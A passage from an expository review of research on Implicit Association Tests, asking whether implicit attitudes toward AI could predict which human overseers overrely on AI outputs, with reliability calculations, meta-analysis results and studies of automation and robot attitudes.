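The true *r* is the correlation researchers would find if they could measure both things perfectly. Suppose the test has a reliability of 0.50 and the measure of overreliance has a reliability of 0.80, though how repeatable overreliance is in practice is a separate question. The square root of 0.50 × 0.80 is about 0.63, so even a perfect correlation between attitude and overreliance would appear as 0.63. A true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.19. Using the test to predict which of two overseers overrelies more on AI would then be right 56% of the time instead of 60%.

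Researchers sometimes use the formula in reverse, dividing the observed correlation by 0.63 to estimate the true one. This is reasonable for studying whether attitudes matter, but it doesn't help an employer, who has to make decisions with the noisy score.

The right reliability figure also depends on when researchers take the measurements. If they measure attitude and overreliance in the same session, conditions specific to that session may affect both. The relevant figure for the test could then be closer to its internal consistency of 0.80, which would raise the limit on the correlation from 0.63 to 0.80. A single-session laboratory study may therefore find a stronger correlation than an employer would by testing people in January and recording their mistakes in June.

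### What averaging several sessions buys

Noise that differs from session to session partly cancels out when researchers average several scores. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average over *k* sessions, where *r* is the reliability of one:

reliability of the average = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

The table applies it to an IAT with a retest reliability of 0.50. The third column gives the highest correlation an employer could see between IAT scores and a measure of overreliance with a reliability of 0.80. The last column shows how many of the top 20 overseers out of 100 would be in the top 20 again if the employer repeated all the sessions.

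| Sessions averaged | Reliability | Highest observable *r* | Still in top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 11 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 13 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 15 |

The prediction for eight sessions matches real data. Greenwald and colleagues report that the average of eight IATs taken over two years had a retest reliability of 0.89. They consider that more than enough to describe one person, and compare the procedure to taking several blood pressure readings before trusting the result.

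A single long session would be more convenient than two on different days, but less effective. Adding trials, as Cummins and Hussey recommend, reduces the 20% of the variation that is noise within a session, but not the 30% that is specific to the day. Even if an endless session removed all the noise, the lasting part would be only 50 of the remaining 80 points, for a retest reliability of about 0.63. Two ordinary sessions should do slightly better.

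Eight sessions would require each overseer to complete 1,520 sorting trials. The self-esteem IAT that Atzeni and colleagues used is a weaker test and would need about 14 sessions to become as repeatable as one sitting with the questionnaire.

Carpenter, Goedderz and Lai (2023), in *Individual Differences in Implicit Bias Can Be Measured Reliably*, had 960 people take the same IAT several times. About half of the variation in single scores reflected lasting differences between people, in line with the meta-analysis. Averaging each person's scores improved the measurement, but it also roughly doubled the variation the scores shared with the attitudes people stated when asked directly. This makes the extra sessions harder to justify if the aim is to learn what overseers will not say.

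### Does the score belong to the person or the situation?

All of these calculations treat differences between sessions as error. Payne and colleagues think this misses what implicit tests are good for. According to their "bias of crowds" model, first published in 2017, a score reflects which ideas come easily to mind at that moment, which depends on the surroundings as well as the person. Individual scores fluctuate, but the average for a place is steady because the place stays the same.

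*Critique of the Bias-of-Crowds Model Simply Restates the Model* (Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg, 2021) takes its main example from an experiment on 18 college campuses, in which other researchers tried nine ways of reducing racial bias and then retested people within days. The paper reports that individuals' scores on the two occasions correlated at only 0.25, while the campus averages correlated at 0.72. The individual figure is probably lower than a full IAT would give, because the experiment used a shortened version with 64 scored trials instead of 120, but the gap between the two figures is still large.

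Connor and Evers objected in 2020 that averaging makes any noisy measure look steady. If people with more racial bias happen to cluster on certain campuses, the campus averages will be stable even if the campus has no influence on anyone. In their example, average scores were slightly higher on Sundays than on Fridays, and the daily averages had a retest correlation of 0.95. Yet the day accounted for about 0.01% of the variation in individual scores, compared with 6% for a person's own earlier score. The stable daily averages therefore don't show that implicit bias depends mainly on the day.

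Payne and colleagues reply that they never denied differences between people, and that a stable individual score does not show that the person's attitude is stable. Students who walk past a Confederate monument every day may consistently score higher because of the monument. Payne and colleagues also concede that scores vary more between individuals than between campuses, but claim that the variation between campuses is more systematic. The two sides agree on most of the facts and disagree about what to call them.

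Other criticisms are harder to answer. Greenwald and Lai point out that Payne and colleagues had not identified which features of a situation explain much of the change in scores. Schimmack (2021), in *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, argues that researchers cannot describe attitudes as fairly stable, as they long have, and also excuse low retest reliability by saying that attitudes change. Retest reliability limits a test's validity only if the thing it measures is stable. He also asks how it could be ethical to give people feedback on their scores if those scores depended only on the moment.

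If scores depend on the situation, the test is less useful for assessing a single overseer. A score from a job interview would partly reflect the interview, and a score from one hospital might not apply at the next. Testing people at their usual workstation would make more sense, but the result could change if they changed teams or the software was updated.

A team's average is more repeatable than one person's score. If 20 overseers each take the test once, the measurement error in their average is about 0.16 standard deviations, compared with 0.71 for one person. This assumes that their errors are independent, which would not be true if they had all heard about the same AI failure that morning. A hospital group could use such averages to examine whether staff in some reading rooms are more favourable to AI than staff in others and, if so, whether workload, training or recent experience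 with the system explains the difference.

The averages are useful only if the teams really differ. When Payne and colleagues randomly shuffled students between campuses, the campus averages became no more stable than individual scores. A hospital group would also need many teams to relate their averages to their rates of missed errors. Even then, a high average would not identify which member of a team was likely to miss the next error.

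## How well do implicit measures predict behaviour in general?

On average, implicit attitude tests predict behaviour weakly. Psychologists have correlated IAT scores with outcomes ranging from votes to where people choose to sit. In three large meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, the average correlation ranged from 0.10 to 0.27. None of them covers reliance on AI, and most of the evidence concerns prejudice between groups of people, so it can only suggest what to expect from a test of attitudes to AI.

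### Three meta-analyses

*Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Poehlman and colleagues, 2009) combined 122 research reports with 14,900 participants. The studies covered nine topics, including race, consumer preferences, politics, personality and drug use. The outcomes were behaviours, judgements and physical reactions, and when a study measured several, the team averaged them into one figure. IAT scores had an average correlation of 0.274 with these outcomes. Self-report measures, such as questionnaires, had a higher average correlation of 0.361, but their results varied much more. For race, however, the IAT had the higher average, at 0.236 compared with 0.117 for self-report.

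*Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues, 2013) covers only race and ethnicity, in 46 reports. It sorts outcomes into six kinds: judgements about people, behaviour towards them, policy preferences, subtle signals such as posture, response times, and brain activity. The IAT's average correlation with these outcomes was 0.14 (0.15 for race and 0.12 for ethnicity), and self-report did about as well at 0.12. The IAT's correlation with subtle signals was only 0.07, although many theories imply that it should predict them well, because they hold that implicit attitudes mainly influence behaviour that people don't deliberately control. The correlation with brain activity was much higher (0.42), but it came from eight samples, and Oswald and colleagues don't consider a brain scan a form of behaviour.

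The largest of the three, *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, 2019), combined 217 reports covering 36,071 participants and many kinds of prejudice, including those based on race, gender, age, sexuality and illness. The average correlation between IAT scores and behaviour was 0.10. It was almost the same in laboratories (0.10), online (0.09) and in real-world settings (0.09), which is encouraging for anyone who wants to use such a test at work.

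| Meta-analysis | Reports | Topics | IAT | Self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenwald, Poehlman and colleagues | 122 | Nine, from race to consumer choice | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Oswald and colleagues | 46 | Race and ethnicity | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Kurdi and colleagues | 217 | Prejudice between social groups | 0.10 | 0.15 for attitudes, 0.08 for stereotypes |

The correlations differ widely between studies. Kurdi and colleagues calculated that the true correlation in a new study would probably lie between −0.14 and 0.32 (a 90% prediction interval). A new IAT could therefore predict behaviour moderately well, not at all, or slightly in the wrong direction. Most of the studies were also far too small. Half had 40 participants or fewer, and a sample of 40 can reliably detect a correlation only if it is at least 0.43. Kurdi and colleagues write that many of the studies should never have been run.

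### Which results should count?

Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015), in *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test Can Have Societally Large Effects*, traced most of the gap between the first two meta-analyses to which results each team counted. The 2009 team counted a correlation only if a familiar theory or the original researchers gave a reason to expect it, whereas Oswald and colleagues counted any outcome that arguably measured discrimination. The 100 correlations that appear identically in both meta-analyses average 0.259, while another 52 that met only Oswald and colleagues' rules average 0.025. Under the 2009 rules, Oswald and colleagues' overall average would have been 0.177.

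Many of the disputed results concern how participants judged or treated White people alone. Across 33 such results, the average correlation with race IAT scores was −0.02. Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek admit that theory gives no strong reason not to expect a relationship, because a race IAT depends as much on feelings about White people as on feelings about Black people. This weakens the seemingly reasonable argument that the results should be left out because nobody expected a relationship. An employer who gives overseers an IAT about AI and humans can't leave out the behaviours it fails to predict, so the lower averages, which include these results, are the safer guide.

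### Matching the test to the behaviour

Attitude researchers have long argued that a measure predicts a behaviour best when both concern the same thing. Oswald and colleagues cite Fishbein and Ajzen's version, the principle of compatibility, under which the measure and the behaviour should match in action, target, context and time. For example, a person's opinion of swimming on Tuesdays is a better guide to whether they will go swimming on Tuesday than their opinion of exercise in general.

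Researchers who used the IAT often ignored this principle, even in the questionnaires they gave alongside it. Oswald and colleagues note that in some studies of whether participants would judge a person guilty of a crime, the questionnaires asked about general feelings towards the person's ethnic group or about the group's economic position. Questions about whether participants saw members of the group as criminal would have been a closer match. In Kurdi and colleagues' collection, one study used an IAT about science and the self to predict plans to enrol in mathematics classes, which is a plausible match, but another related race attitudes to smoking.

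Kurdi and colleagues tested whether better-designed studies found higher correlations. They picked out studies with five features:

- The main aim was to relate implicit attitudes to behaviour.
- The behaviour involved a comparison, such as donations to a Black student group relative to a White one.
- The test was a standard IAT or a similar timed test, the Implicit Relational Assessment Procedure.
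- The attribute categories were true opposites.
- The test and the behaviour closely matched.

Only 13 studies had all five features. Their 24 correlations averaged 0.37, compared with 0.02 for six samples that did poorly on these features. The table shows how the average fell as Kurdi and colleagues relaxed the requirements. The last column gives the number of participants a study would need to detect each correlation reliably.

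| Studies included | Independent samples | Average *r* | Participants needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five features | 13 | 0.37 | 54 |
| No requirement for opposites or comparative behaviour | 37 | 0.23 | 145 |
| Only the main aim required | 111 | 0.13 | 461 |
| All studies | 253 | 0.10 | 782 |

A correlation of 0.37 would be useful, but it is weak evidence of what a careful new study would find. It is based on only 24 of the 2,240 correlations in the meta-analysis, about 1%, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.18 to 0.54. Kurdi and colleagues also combined these features because each was already associated with higher correlations in the same data, so some of the advantage may be due to chance. As for the first feature, researchers may describe a correlation as the main aim of their study because it turned out to be strong, and Kurdi and colleagues could not rule this out.

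The evidence for matching is mixed. When the coders who rated the match knew the studies' results, the predicted correlation rose from 0.05 for poorly matched studies to 0.14 for well-matched ones. When an additional coder rated every study without knowing the results, the relationship was about a third as strong and no longer statistically significant. For self-report measures, the same coder's ratings showed a clear benefit from matching. Matching may still help the IAT, but the meta-analysis supports it more strongly for questionnaires.

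Matching also raises a difficulty specific to AI. An IAT about AI and humans compares the two, so the behaviour that matches it best is also a comparison, such as how much more often a person accepts wrong advice from an AI than the same advice from a colleague. But a hospital mostly needs to know how often its radiologists accept wrong advice from the AI. A radiologist who accepts all advice would show no difference between the two sources and still be very overreliant. A researcher could therefore get a higher correlation by predicting a behaviour that matters less to the hospital.

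### Do small correlations matter?

Oswald and colleagues concluded that IATs are poor predictors of discrimination. Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek replied that correlations of this size can still have large consequences for society, because small effects add up when they apply to many people or to the same person many times.

Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek illustrate the first case with the New York police. According to a 1999 report, officers stopped a larger share of each precinct's Black residents than of its White residents, by 38% on average. They assume that officers' IAT scores correlate at 0.148 with the size of this gap. They then compare a force whose officers all score one standard deviation below the average with one whose officers all score one standard deviation above it. The gap would be smaller in the lower-scoring force by nearly 10,000 stops a year, or 5.7% of all stops.

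In the second case, a small effect is repeated on the same people. Suppose members of one group have a 99% chance of a good outcome each time they deal with an institution, while members of another have a 98% chance. The correlation between group and outcome is only 0.041. After 25 encounters, however, 78% of the first group and 60% of the second will have had only good outcomes. Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek also mention a trial in which aspirin reduced the rate of heart attacks from 2.16% to 1.27%. The correlation was 0.035, but the researchers stopped the trial early because the benefit was clear.

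Oswald and colleagues argued in reply, in *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (2015), that all the meta-analyses show that IAT scores explain at most a small part of the variation in discrimination, even in controlled laboratory studies. They objected that the thought experiments "depend crucially on untested and arguably untenable assumptions" about the world outside the laboratory.

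The objection is a good one, because researchers in the aspirin trial decided at random who took aspirin, so the correlation reflects what aspirin did. A correlation between officers' scores and their stops could arise in other ways. For example, officers in some precincts might have higher scores and also have orders to stop more people. Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek also had no figures for variation between individual officers, so they used variation between precincts. Their example of repeated encounters shows that small gaps between groups accumulate, but the correlation is between group and outcome, so the example gives no reason to think that an IAT could identify the people responsible for the gap.

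The arithmetic does apply to AI oversight if attitude influences reliance. Imagine a hospital group whose AI produces 10,000 wrong findings a year. Its radiologists differ in the share they accept, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and this share correlates at 0.10 with their attitude to AI. If the correlation is causal, making everyone's attitude less favourable by one standard deviation would lower the share by one percentage point and prevent about 100 mistakes a year. That could be worth some effort, although changing people's scores might not change what they do.

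The two sides largely agree on the risks of using IAT scores to judge individuals. Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek warn that using the scores to classify people as likely to discriminate risks "undesirably high rates of erroneous classifications". Kurdi and colleagues, who include Greenwald and Banaji, advise against using a single IAT about social groups to decide whom to hire. Both sides had outside interests in the debate. Greenwald and Nosek were officers of Project Implicit, and Oswald and two others on his team were consultants for a company that advises on social science evidence in legal cases.

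### Does the IAT add anything to asking?

Even a strong correlation would not justify giving overseers an IAT if a cheaper questionnaire predicted the same mistakes. The IAT also needs incremental validity, meaning that it improves on the predictions researchers can make from other measures. In both the 2009 and 2019 meta-analyses, the IAT and self-report each improved on predictions made from the other alone. In Kurdi and colleagues' analysis, the standardised coefficient was 0.14 for implicit measures and 0.11 for self-report, each with the other measure held constant.

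An implicit measure can improve prediction even if it measures the same attitude as a questionnaire. Suppose that liking AI makes people overrely on it, and that a questionnaire and an IAT both measure this attitude with some error. Using both will predict overreliance better than using the questionnaire alone, because their errors partly cancel out. A second questionnaire might help just as much. To find out whether the IAT measures a separate attitude, researchers have to correct for the error in both measures.

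Kurdi and colleagues used structural equation modelling, which takes each measure's reliability into account when estimating how the underlying attitudes relate to behaviour. However, only 20% of the studies reported the reliability of their implicit measure, and only 33% reported it for their self-report measure. The team replaced the missing reliabilities with randomly drawn plausible values, repeated the analysis 1,000 times and described the results as tentative.

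Schimmack, a critic of the IAT, thinks even these estimates are too high. He argues that the correction accounts for random noise but not for systematic error, such as a lasting skill at sorting tasks that is unrelated to attitude. Even if the estimate is right, a perfectly reliable IAT would explain only about 2% of the variation in behaviour beyond what self-report explains (the square of 0.14), and real scores would explain less. He also objects that the meta-analysis did not correct for publication bias, the tendency of weak results to stay unpublished. This seems less serious, because Kurdi and colleagues tested for it in several ways and found no sign of it. Unpublished results had a higher average correlation (0.15) than published ones (0.09).

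Schimmack argues more broadly that IATs and self-report mostly measure the same attitudes, and that the IAT measures them badly. He cites data from Vianello and Bar-Anan, which include self-ratings, IAT scores and evaluative priming scores on several topics. If implicit attitudes were separate, two implicit tests should correlate more strongly with each other than with self-ratings. On politics, the IAT correlated at 0.63 with self-ratings but only 0.38 with priming. On race, the figures were 0.31 and 0.24. Priming is a noisy test that will correlate weakly with almost anything, so the comparison is a little unfair to the IAT. On race, however, priming correlated more strongly with the IAT (0.24) than with self-ratings (0.15).

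Vianello and Bar-Anan analysed the same data and concluded that implicit attitudes do predict behaviour separately from explicit attitudes. The table gives each team's estimates for past votes and voting intentions. Schimmack ran the rival model himself to get its figures.

| | Self-reported politics | Implicit politics |
|---|---|---|
| Past voting, Vianello and Bar-Anan's model | 0.10 | 0.66 |
| Past voting, Schimmack's model | 0.71 | 0.11 |
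| Intended vote, Vianello and Bar-Anan's model | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Intended vote, Schimmack's model | 0.88 | −0.17 |

The two models lead to nearly opposite conclusions about past voting. After correction for measurement error, implicit and self-reported politics correlated at about 0.9, so very few people differed on the two. The data therefore provide little evidence about which one predicts voting, and a small change in assumptions can change the answer. Schimmack's model is simpler and fits the data better, which is a reason to prefer it. A researcher who found this much overlap between implicit and self-reported attitudes to AI would face the same problem and would probably do best to use the questionnaire.

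Kurdi, Ratliff and Cunningham defended the IAT in 2021. In the passages Schimmack quotes, they write that his findings are "not at all incompatible" with how many researchers think about implicit evaluation, and that plenty of evidence shows direct and indirect measures diverging. *On the Death of Implicit Association Tests (IATs)*, a journal editorial, presents their position as saying that the two kinds of measure overlap, so established theories would predict a high correlation between them. Schimmack replies that researchers spent decades presenting the IAT as a way to measure something self-report could not. If both measure the same thing, he sees no reason to use the IAT, which is more expensive.

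In one study, more than 3,000 medical students took a race IAT and rated their feelings towards racial groups three times over six years. Their IAT scores correlated with each other at 0.37 to 0.40 but with their ratings at only 0.17 to 0.20. The IAT scores therefore contained something lasting that the ratings did not. Schimmack thinks it comes from the method, while a defender of the IAT could call it a lasting implicit attitude. Correlations between tests cannot settle this argument, although Elder and colleagues' finding that sorting skill is more stable than the associations supports Schimmack's explanation. A better test would be whether this lasting part predicts what people do.

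So far, the results of such tests are mostly disappointing. In a blog post, *The (lacking) predictive validity of the race IAT*, Schimmack went through the 21 race-IAT studies in Kurdi and colleagues' data that had at least 100 participants. The median correlation with the outcomes was about 0.07. That figure may undersell the test, since he judged several of the studies unsuitable. Some, for example, related Black participants' scores to the discrimination they had experienced. Four of the more relevant studies give a clearer picture:

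- Among 1,057 people, race IAT scores correlated at 0.17 with how they intended to vote in the 2008 US presidential election, in which Barack Obama ran against John McCain. When the researchers took political orientation into account, self-reported racial attitudes still added to the prediction and the IAT added nothing.
- In a study of 335 people before the 2012 election, the race IAT did not predict whether they planned to vote for Obama.
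- In a study of contact with Black people, IAT scores correlated with the amount of contact at 0.14 (ignoring the sign), compared with 0.27 and 0.31 for two self-report measures. Schimmack reanalysed the data and found that the IAT added nothing to self-report.
- Physicians took the race IAT and recommended treatment for an invented patient, whose race the researchers varied. The physicians showed racial bias on the IAT, but it did not predict their recommendations.

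Of these participants, the physicians are the most like overseers, because they were making a professional judgement. But each physician judged only one hypothetical case, which is a weak measure of behaviour, and the result might be different over many real patients.

The evidence for the suicide IAT, which Greenwald and Lai count as a success, has also become less convincing. Schimmack collected eight studies that tested whether adding such an IAT to other information improves predictions of suicide attempts over the next three to six months. Five found a statistically significant benefit, but the studies were small, with an average of 124 participants and 15 attempts. By his estimate, studies of this size should find a significant benefit only about 42% of the time, or in three or four cases out of eight. The difference is slight, but it suggests that some studies that found no significant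 benefit may have gone unpublished. None of the results met the stricter standard of significance that several IAT researchers have recommended for new discoveries.

### What carries over to AI

A reasonable guess, before looking at any studies of AI, is that an AI IAT would correlate with overreliance at about 0.1, with wide uncertainty. The editorial on the IAT's "death" stresses that the IAT is a method and that researchers have to judge each test separately. A well-made AI IAT could predict behaviour better than the average race IAT does. IATs about soft drinks, for example, are good at predicting whether people choose Coke or Pepsi.

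Relying on an AI system may be more like choosing a drink than like racial discrimination. Overseers can usually say whether they like a system, and most have little reason to be embarrassed about it. Self-report tends to predict behaviour well in these circumstances. Oswald and colleagues point out that it beat the IAT on seven of the nine topics in the 2009 meta-analysis, often by a wide margin. The seven included consumer and political preferences, which the IAT also predicted relatively well. The 2009 meta-analysis also found that both measures predicted behaviour better when they agreed with each other. An IAT about AI might therefore work best when a questionnaire gives much the same result, in which case the IAT would be unnecessary.

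The IAT also suits AI less well than it suits elections or soft drinks. The 2009 team found that IATs predicted behaviour better when liking one category implied disliking the other. Someone who supports one presidential candidate usually opposes the rival, so comparing the two captures most of the relevant attitudes. An overseer can easily like both AI and people. A test without the comparison would avoid this problem, but it might predict even less. In Kurdi and colleagues' data, single-category IATs and other variants had an average correlation with behaviour of 0.06, compared with 0.10 for the standard version.

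The usual argument for implicit tests is that they help most when people hide their views. The 2009 meta-analysis supports this, since self-reports predicted behaviour less well on socially sensitive topics. The argument would apply to overseers who have stopped checking carefully.

Later evidence weakens this argument. Kurdi and colleagues found that the sensitivity of a topic made no difference to how well either kind of measure predicted behaviour. They suggest that their topics may all have been too sensitive to show a contrast, or that people who hide a prejudice in a questionnaire also hide it in their behaviour. Oswald and colleagues suggest that the IAT had an early advantage on race because the questionnaires were poor. Two other meta-analyses had found that self-reported prejudice correlated with behaviour at 0.24 and 0.26, about twice the figure for questionnaires in the IAT studies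 and as high as the race IAT's 0.236.

An AI IAT also measures how much overseers like the software, which they would probably admit to anyway. They might not admit to careless checking, and a test that paired "me" with "careful" or "careless" would be closer to that subject. But it would resemble self-esteem IATs, which have a poor record. In the data Schimmack discusses, self-esteem IAT scores correlated at only 0.13 with self-ratings and 0.02 with priming. A person who wanted to look careful could also fake the result. According to the editorial, people can fake IATs in several ways, such as speeding up, slowing down or making deliberate errors, and this is harder to detect than researchers first thought.

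The IAT may be most useful for predicting decisions that people make with little thought. Kurdi and colleagues found that self-report had a correlation of only 0.01 with behaviour that was hard to control, but 0.16 with behaviour that was easy to control. The IAT's correlation was about the same in both cases. If this applies to AI, an IAT might predict who will click through the sixtieth permission request of the afternoon better than a questionnaire would, though still not well. For a considered review of a high-stakes change, the questionnaire should do at least as well as the IAT.

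## What happened when implicit tests were applied to automation, robots and AI?

People with more negative implicit attitudes to AI seem to use its advice less, at least until they learn how well it performs. This finding comes from two experiments, apparently the only ones to compare scores on an IAT about AI with how much people used an AI's advice. Other researchers have compared scores with trust ratings or stated attitudes. None of these studies seems to have included working overseers or tested whether a score predicts who will accept an AI's errors.

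### Trust in an X-ray screening aid

Merritt, Heimbaugh and colleagues (2013) were the first to study whether implicit attitudes to automation affect trust in a particular system. Participants filled in a questionnaire about their propensity to trust (their general readiness to trust machines) and took an IAT about automation. They then screened X-ray images with an automated aid. The researchers varied how many errors the aid made and how obvious the errors were, so each participant used it when it was clearly good, when it was clearly poor and when its quality was hard to judge.

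IAT scores did not correlate significantly with stated propensity to trust. When the aid's quality was hard to judge, both measures predicted how much people trusted it, and their effects were additive. When the aid made obvious errors, the effect of each measure depended on the other, and people who scored high on both trusted the aid more than the rest.

This is the best evidence that an implicit test about machines can add something to a questionnaire. Two noisy measures of the same attitude can each improve a prediction, but they should also correlate with each other, and these two had no detectable correlation. The IAT may therefore have picked up something that the questionnaire missed, perhaps a separate attitude to automation or a feeling that questions about "machines" in general don't measure.

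Some people went on trusting the aid when it made obvious errors, which resembles overreliance, but the study measured trust rather than reliance. Participants also took the IAT shortly before they used the aid, so an employer who tested people months ahead would probably find a weaker link.

### Who ignores an algorithm's advice?

Turel and Kalhan came closer to measuring reliance in 2023. They wanted to explain algorithm aversion, the reluctance to use an algorithm's advice even when it would help. Most earlier explanations concerned conscious reasoning, such as a belief that algorithms can't handle unusual cases. Turel and Kalhan suggested that people are also implicitly prejudiced against AI and react to it as foreign and threatening, much as they might react to an unfamiliar group of people.

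On this account, people feel the prejudice but try to override it, so they are willing to take some advice from an algorithm, but less willing the stronger their prejudice is. As they see how the algorithm performs, they have better information and give the initial feeling less weight. Turel and Kalhan base this second step partly on the somatic marker hypothesis, the theory behind the gambling experiments that Lee and See cite. It holds that bodily feelings steer people's choices before they can explain them. Turel and Kalhan also draw on a theory from consumer research, which holds that people use whatever information comes to mind easily unless they have something more informative.

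Four studies tested this account, two of them with an IAT. Both IAT studies, with 675 and 317 participants, supported it. People with more implicit prejudice relied less on the AI's advice, and the link weakened as they learned how the AI performed. The other two studies, with 255 and 332 participants, ruled out some alternative explanations.

The link is probably real, because the samples are much larger than in most IAT research and Turel and Kalhan registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. But even a very weak link can be statistically significant in a large sample. Among 675 people, a correlation of 0.08 is enough. The result is therefore consistent with the average of about 0.1 in research on prejudice, and it gives no reason to expect that an employer could rank people by their scores.

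A 2025 experiment makes it less certain that prejudice is the right word. Zhuang, Deschrijver, Turel and colleagues asked 500 people to divide resources between agents, some human and some AI, that had supposedly estimated numbers of dots. The team expected participants to discriminate more against the AI agents, but participants treated both kinds much the same. They favoured whichever agent had agreed with their own decision.

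The experiment included no implicit test, so it doesn't show whether people with more negative IAT scores were meaner to the AI. It suggests that disliking AI may have little effect on behaviour, even when people can easily act on that dislike. Whether the AI agreed with them mattered more. This could be a problem for oversight, because an overseer who favours an AI that usually agrees with them may be least critical when both have made the same mistake.

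### Rejecting advice and missing errors

Turel and Kalhan's result links negative scores to using an algorithm too little. Employers who worry about careless approvals have the opposite problem, and the result doesn't show that positive scores go with too much reliance.

People can score similarly on a measure of how much advice they take and still let through very different numbers of errors. Suppose two overseers each review 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong.

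| | Correct outputs accepted (of 900) | Wrong outputs accepted (of 100) | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer A | 885 | 5 | 890 |
| Overseer B | 830 | 60 | 890 |

Overseers A and B rely on the AI equally often, so a test that predicted total reliance perfectly would give them the same score, even though B lets through 12 times as many errors as A. Because most of the outputs are correct, total reliance depends mainly on how people respond to correct outputs. IAT scores could therefore correlate with total reliance only because sceptics reject correct outputs, even if the scores were unrelated to who catches the wrong ones.

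The direction could even reverse, as it did with the complacency questionnaire that Singh and colleagues used. Researchers can settle this only by recording responses to right and wrong outputs separately.

### What changes once people know the system

The fading link is the more important result for employers, because most overseers work with the same system for months or years. If implicit attitude matters mainly at the start, a test would predict less about experienced staff than about newcomers.

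The fading may not be unique to implicit attitudes. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues gave participants an X-ray screening task with advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. Early in the task, participants with more positive self-reported attitudes toward the aid relied on it more, but later they did not. People may draw on both implicit and explicit attitudes when they don't yet know how good a system is.

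Similarly, in the X-ray study that used the automation IAT, implicit attitude contributed independently to trust when the aid's quality was hard to judge. In both this study and Turel and Kalhan's, the test was informative when people had little information to judge by. The agreement is loose, because one study measured trust and the other measured use of advice, but it suggests that the test's usefulness depends on how much information people have rather than how much time they have.

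Many overseers get very little information about how often their system is wrong. A radiologist may learn months later that a dismissed finding was cancer, or may never learn it. A programmer who approves a risky command may see no consequences for weeks. If an overseer has properly verified 20 outputs and found no errors, the system could still plausibly be wrong up to 14% of the time. To rule out an error rate above 1%, they would need to verify about 300 in a row without finding an error. Overseers who rarely verify anything could remain in the early stage for years, with their first feelings about AI still affecting what they do. A software update could also return experienced staff to that stage, because what they learned about the old version may no longer apply.

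Learning about a system doesn't necessarily make people better at catching its errors either. An overseer who learns that an AI is right 99% of the time has good reason to drop any prejudice against it, and may stop checking. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, many readers followed the AI's wrong suggestions after a run of correct ones. If experience wears away an implicit prejudice against AI, it might also remove some protection against such errors.

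### Other behaviour towards robots

Research on robots adds little evidence about reliance. The conference paper *Do You Know if You Trust a Robot?* describes an experiment in which participants took an IAT about trust in humans and robots. They then interacted with robots of three forms over three trials, in which each robot could behave reliably or unreliably. In a fourth trial, they chose the robot they preferred.

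On average, participants' IAT scores showed reservations about trusting robots compared with humans. Trust ratings on two questionnaires depended mainly on whether the robot had been reliable. The abstract gives no correlation between a person's IAT score and the robot they chose, and the design would make one hard to find because every option in the final trial was a robot. A general preference for humans gave participants no reason to choose one robot over another. A choice between a robot's help and a person's would have matched the IAT better.

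Spatola and Wudarczyk reported in 2020 that implicit attitudes to robots predict prosocial behaviour, or actions that benefit others. Kindness to a robot may well depend on liking it, but is very different from checking its work.

Newer studies have not combined an implicit test with a measure of behaviour. In 2025, a study on Army robots used an implicit test but did not measure behaviour, and the experiment with dot estimates had no implicit test. No study from 2026 seems to combine the two. That leaves Turel and Kalhan's two experiments as the evidence on whether implicit attitudes predict reliance, and no other team has repeated them yet.

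### Most people score as preferring humans

On an IAT that compares AI or robots with humans, most people respond faster when humans share a key with pleasant words. *Dissociation between Users' Explicit and Implicit Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence* (Fietta, Zecchinato and colleagues, 2022) has the largest sample. The researchers recruited 1,139 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, around New Year 2021, and kept 829 after removing incomplete and careless responses.

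The study's test used pictures of a machine and a person doing the same job: a drone or a delivery boy with a pizza, a driverless car or a human driver, a military drone or a soldier, a voice assistant or a human operator, and an automated or a staffed production line. By the study's cut-offs, 77% of participants implicitly preferred humans, 6% preferred AI and 17% had no preference. Yet 70% said their opinion of AI was positive, and only 6% said it was negative.

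Fietta and colleagues conclude that 87% of the participants had a "dissociation" between their implicit and explicit attitudes, and that attitudes to technology suffer from "unconscious and innate biases". The 87% figure is much less striking than it sounds, because the question was about AI alone, while the IAT compared AI with humans. Someone who likes AI but likes people more would answer the question positively and score as preferring humans on the IAT. Fietta and colleagues would count that person as dissociated, even though their attitudes don't conflict.

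The cut-offs add to the problem, because participants counted as consistent only if they fell in matching thirds of two scales that measure different things. The study also included nothing that could show that a bias is innate. Fietta and colleagues themselves suspect that science-fiction films have taught people to see AI as dangerous. They recommend that future studies ask people to compare AI with humans directly, for example at delivering parcels or driving.

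Diana, Kawahara and colleagues (2022), in *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents*, found a milder preference for humans. In two online experiments, 158 Dutch and 162 Japanese participants took one IAT comparing pictures of robots with human faces and another comparing computer-drawn avatars with human faces. Positive D scores meant a preference for humans, and the averages in the two experiments were 0.26 and 0.27 for robots and 0.31 and 0.32 for avatars.

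Participants saw faces from their own country in the first experiment and from the other country in the second. The average scores barely changed, so the preference for humans does not seem to depend on familiar-looking faces. Robots have long appeared as heroes in Japanese popular culture, and the Japanese participants were more positive than the Dutch on some parts of a questionnaire, but the two groups' IAT scores did not differ significantly. MacDorman and colleagues had found a similar pattern in 2009 with Japanese and American participants. These results are some evidence that robot IAT scores do not merely reflect the stories people grew up with.

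An employer can't tell from the average preference which overseers differ from it. In Diana and colleagues' samples, robot D scores had a standard deviation of about 0.32. If the test is as repeatable as the average IAT, a person with a score of 0.26 could have anything from a slight preference for robots to a strong preference for humans. Most of the sample's scores fall within that range.

### Do the scores agree with what people say?

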